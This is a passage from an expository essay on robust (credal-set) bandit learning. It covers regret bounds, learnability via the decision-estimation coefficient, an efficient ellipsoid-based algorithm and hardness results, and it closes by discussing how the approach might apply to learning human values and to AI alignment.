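This robot is pessimistic about what will happen under each hypothesis but optimistic about which hypothesis is true. Cohen and Hutter's agent is instead pessimistic about which hypothesis is true, so it needs a mentor to explore for it. Optimism is acceptable in a bandit because every round starts afresh and a bad trial can do only limited harm. If one jam could destroy the robot, a low regret bound would do little to justify that optimism.

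### The agnostic alternative

The usual response to misspecification is agnostic learning, which assumes nothing about the environment and tries to match the best strategy in a given class. In a bandit, the learner might try to match the best single arm in hindsight. If the number of arms is finite, regret over *N* rounds grows only as √*N*, even when an adversary sets the rewards.

An agnostic learner can do better than the robust benchmark requires. Suppose the robot's only hypothesis is that the chance of a jam lies between 5% and 60%. The main road's worst average is then 28 minutes, so the robot can take the side street forever and have no regret by that benchmark. If jams happen on 5% of trips, an agnostic learner would discover this, take the main road, and average close to 11.5 minutes.

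The argument for the lower benchmark is that the higher one is often unattainable. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, point out that agnostic regret grows with the square root of the number of strategies, which makes it too large to be useful for very large classes. With infinitely many arms, the standard methods need the reward in each round to depend on the arm in some regular way, such as linearly. A city's traffic may not meet this condition, since a small change to the timing of its lights can lead to a completely different pattern of jams.

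The difficulty is worse when each round involves several decisions. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) cites a family of such problems in which regret against the best choice in hindsight must grow exponentially with the number of decisions per round. Regret against the worst-case benchmark avoids this exponential growth.

### Kosoy's bound for linear hypotheses

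Kosoy's thesis illustrates its main result with traffic lights. Residents of one neighbourhood drive to the beach or the cinema, and other drivers cross both routes. Each day, the learner sets the lights and observes how many people drove on each road. It assumes that the expected numbers of leisure trips and crossing trips are constant. It assumes nothing about how residents divide their trips between beach and cinema, which may depend on the weather, the films or the lights. A hypothesis consists of two numbers, although there are infinitely many ways to set the lights.

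Kosoy proves that regret grows roughly as √*N* in this example and in a broad class like it. The main conditions are that:

- each credal set restricts only the average outcome, and does so by linear equations;
- a short list of unknown numbers determines the equations, and enters them linearly;
- the reward function is convex in the outcome and doesn't change too steeply.

Leaving out logarithms and a term that hardly depends on *N*, the bound is proportional to

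(*R*/*S*) × *Z*² × *W*^(5/6) × √*N*,

where *Z* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a hypothesis and *W* is the number of equations. The number of arms doesn't appear. *R* measures roughly how much the equations can magnify errors.

*S* measures how squarely the equations cut through the set of possible outcomes. For example, if a line crosses a disc of radius 1 near the centre, moving the line by 0.01 barely changes the length of the part inside. If the line is 0.99 from the centre, moving it 0.01 inwards makes that part about 41% longer. Similarly, when a credal set only grazes the edge of the set of possible outcomes, *S* is small, and a slight error about the equations can greatly change what the adversary can do. Kosoy shows that some dependence on *R* and *S* is unavoidable.

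The restriction to equations also matters. Kosoy gives a family of problems in which, in the limit, inequalities replace the equations. In that limit, regret over *N* rounds must grow at least as fast as *N*^((*D* − 3)/(*D* − 1)), where *D* is the number of dimensions of the arms. At that rate, with 101 dimensions, multiplying the number of rounds by 100 multiplies the regret by about 91, so the learner hardly improves. The delivery robot could cope with ranges because it had only two hypotheses to tell apart.

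### Which classes a learner can master

Appel and Kosoy ask the same question for credal sets of any shape. Their answer uses the decision-estimation coefficient, which other researchers had introduced for ordinary hypotheses. Suppose the learner has an estimate of how the world responds to each action. Some hypotheses make nearly the same predictions as this estimate about the actions the learner is likely to take next, so it can't distinguish them from the estimate by taking those actions. The coefficient is roughly the largest regret the learner could have if one of these hypotheses were true, assuming it chooses its actions as well as possible. When the coefficient is small, the learner either has fairly low regret in each round or learns something from it.

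In the robust version, a hypothesis counts as close to the estimate if its credal sets contain, or nearly contain, the estimate's predictions. Appel and Kosoy prove that if the coefficient shrinks fast enough as the definition of "close" becomes stricter, and the learner can form good estimates, then regret grows no faster than *T* raised to some fixed power less than 1. If the coefficient shrinks too slowly, no algorithm can achieve this. The coefficient therefore shows whether a class is learnable in this sense, but not exactly how fast regret grows, because their upper and lower bounds don't match.

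For a finite class, the estimates come from a simulated prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's predictions differ from it. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. This means no bettor can profit forever, so the market's predictions can't stay far from a true hypothesis. With 1,000 hypotheses and 99% confidence, the total error is at most about 12 on Appel and Kosoy's measure, however many rounds there are.

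The market also needs a pessimistic bettor. Suppose a true hypothesis implies only that an arm's reward is at least 0.7. If the reward is always 0.8 and the market keeps predicting 0.9, the prediction is consistent with the hypothesis but too high. The pessimistic bettor profits from such errors, which pushes the prediction down.

Several hypotheses can be true at once, since a vague one and a precise one may both fit the world. Appel and Kosoy's learner does nearly as well as the best guarantee that any true hypothesis offers. If jams happen on 5% of trips, the hypotheses 5–20% and 5–60% are both true, and the robot has to match the 16 minutes that the narrower one guarantees.

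Appel and Kosoy also improve the bound for linear robust bandits, replacing *Z*² with *Z*, and extend the method to tasks with several steps. But they don't show that their algorithm can run in a reasonable time.

### A learner that runs in reasonable time

Kosoy and Pathak give such an algorithm for one special case. The arms and the outcomes each form a ball, the reward is linear, and a hypothesis is again a set of linear equations linking the arm to the average outcome. They begin with a simple version that works in blocks of *n* rounds. For each arm, the learner keeps an initially empty set of average outcomes that it has reason to treat as possible.

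1. If some arm's set is empty, the learner picks that arm. Otherwise, it finds the lowest reward in each arm's set and picks the arm for which this is highest.
2. It plays that arm for *n* rounds and averages the outcomes.
3. If the average lies outside the arm's set, it enlarges the set to include it. Otherwise, it changes nothing.

The learner represents all these sets with a single ellipsoid (a stretched ball in many dimensions), so an outcome from one arm also changes what it expects from others. The ellipsoid grows only when the evidence requires it. It may omit many outcomes that the adversary could produce, but it contains almost nothing far from what the true hypothesis allows. This makes the learner optimistic, because its estimates of the arms' guaranteed values are, if anything, too high.

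If a block doesn't change the ellipsoid, its average outcome was already in the arm's set. The reward was then at least the lowest in that set, which falls short of the benchmark by at most about 1/√*n* per round, or √*n* for the block. A block that does change the ellipsoid may go badly in every round. But each change at least doubles a measure of the ellipsoid's size, so the number of changes grows only with the logarithm of *n*. Ignoring constants, the total regret is at most about

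*n* log *n* + *T*/√*n*.

Choosing *n* = *T*^(2/3) roughly balances the two terms. For a million rounds, this gives 100 blocks of 10,000 rounds each and regret on the order of 10,000, ignoring the logarithm.

The learner doesn't have to identify the whole true hypothesis. Outcomes that the adversary never uses may never enter the ellipsoid, but they also cause the learner no loss.

The better algorithm ends a block as soon as the outcomes have strayed far enough from the ellipsoid. When it scores the arms, it also penalizes outcomes outside the ellipsoid, which the simple version ignores. These changes reduce regret to about √*T*, or on the order of 1,000 for a million rounds. Kosoy and Pathak report that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, found this improvement after they gave it their notes.

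Small changes to the problem make it intractable. If the outcomes form a simplex, the set of all probability distributions over a finite list, a learner that always ran in polynomial time would disprove a standard conjecture in computer science. The same holds if the arms form a cube. This is a serious limitation because finite lists of outcomes are common. In a medical example from Kosoy's thesis, a patient has or lacks each of three symptoms every month, which gives eight possible outcomes.

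The proofs use the well-known hard problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. Each dimension of the cube stands for one point, and Kosoy and Pathak construct a hypothesis under which an arm's guaranteed value rises with the number of links between the groups. With 50 points, the cube has only 100 faces but more than 10¹⁵ corners. Finding the best arm is therefore hard even for someone who knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also give a case in which finding the best arm is easy but learning is still hard.

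These results concern the hardest cases, so practical methods might still do well on typical ones. It is not yet known which other classes allow a fast learner with a guarantee.

### The truth must still be in the class

A hypothesis no longer has to describe the whole world, but at least one must be correct about the part it describes. Suppose the chance of a jam is really 35%, which neither of the robot's hypotheses allows. In 50 trips, the robot has about an even chance of meeting fewer than 18 jams and keeping the light-traffic hypothesis. If it then stayed on the main road, it would average 20.5 minutes, although the hypothesis guarantees 16 and the side street takes 18.

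A designer can always make the class contain a true hypothesis by adding one that allows anything to happen. This does much less damage than adding every possible value function to an admissible set, which left the town's planners with no reason to prefer any plan. The robust learner doesn't take the worst case across its hypotheses, so a vague one mainly lengthens its learning. But if the vague hypothesis is the only true one, the benchmark drops to the worst possible outcome. If the robot knew only that either road takes between 10 and 40 minutes, its benchmark would be 40 minutes, which it could meet by choosing roads at random.

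The class therefore needs to contain a hypothesis that is both true and informative. Widening each hypothesis slightly would allow for small errors, but in the linear setting it would also turn equations into inequalities, and Kosoy's lower bound suggests that learning could then become very slow.

### Carrying the method over to values

In all of these theorems, the learner knows the reward function, so the worst case covers only harms that reduce the reward. In Kosoy's small traffic model, the reward depends only on the time drivers spend at red lights, so a learner could have very low regret and still set the lights in a way that makes crossing dangerous.

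One could try to treat people's values as another unknown fact about the world. The theory covers a simple case, in which the outcome is the reward itself and each hypothesis lists the weights that determine the average reward. The learner could estimate those weights if, after every choice, it saw that choice's true value as a number.

In practice, the learner is more likely to see ratings. Suppose people rate answer A at 8 and answer B at 9. If A's rating exceeds its true value by at most 1 and B's by at most 5, the guaranteed values are 7 and 4, so a cautious learner picks A. If the limits are swapped, the guaranteed values are 3 and 8, and it picks B. The ratings are the same in both cases, so the learner can't find out which limits are right by collecting more ratings. Someone has to supply the limits, just as someone has to supply the average error for a quantilizer.

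A hypothesis about values might also leave some of them unspecified, as a credal set can with the probabilities of some events. The worst case could then cover goods that nobody had listed, such as the third good in the earlier example. But almost any action affects something unlisted, so doing nothing will often look safest unless the designer limits how much unlisted things can matter.

The best argument for the approach concerns people's behaviour more than their values. Kosoy and Pathak present their work as a small step in a programme Kosoy set out in 2018, which treats aligning AI with human interests as a problem in learning theory. They imagine a world of many agents, where AI systems try to act for their users and each agent has only partial information about the others' behaviour and goals.

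Complete hypotheses are a poor fit for a world with other agents, because two agents can't have exact models of each other. Assuming that the other agent's strategy belongs to some class may not help, since a strategy that learns to do well against everything in the class may not belong to the class. A partial hypothesis could describe a few regularities in a user's behaviour and leave the rest unspecified.

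This would help a system predict its user, but inferring what the user wants requires a further assumption about how behaviour reflects values. The max-min rule complicates that inference. Suppose someone accepts a bet that wins 10 or loses 8 because they think the chances are even. A robust learner that allows any chance of winning between 40% and 60% calculates a worst-case expected value of −0.8 and refuses. To make it accept, a designer would have to score the win at more than 12, even though it is worth only 10 to the person.
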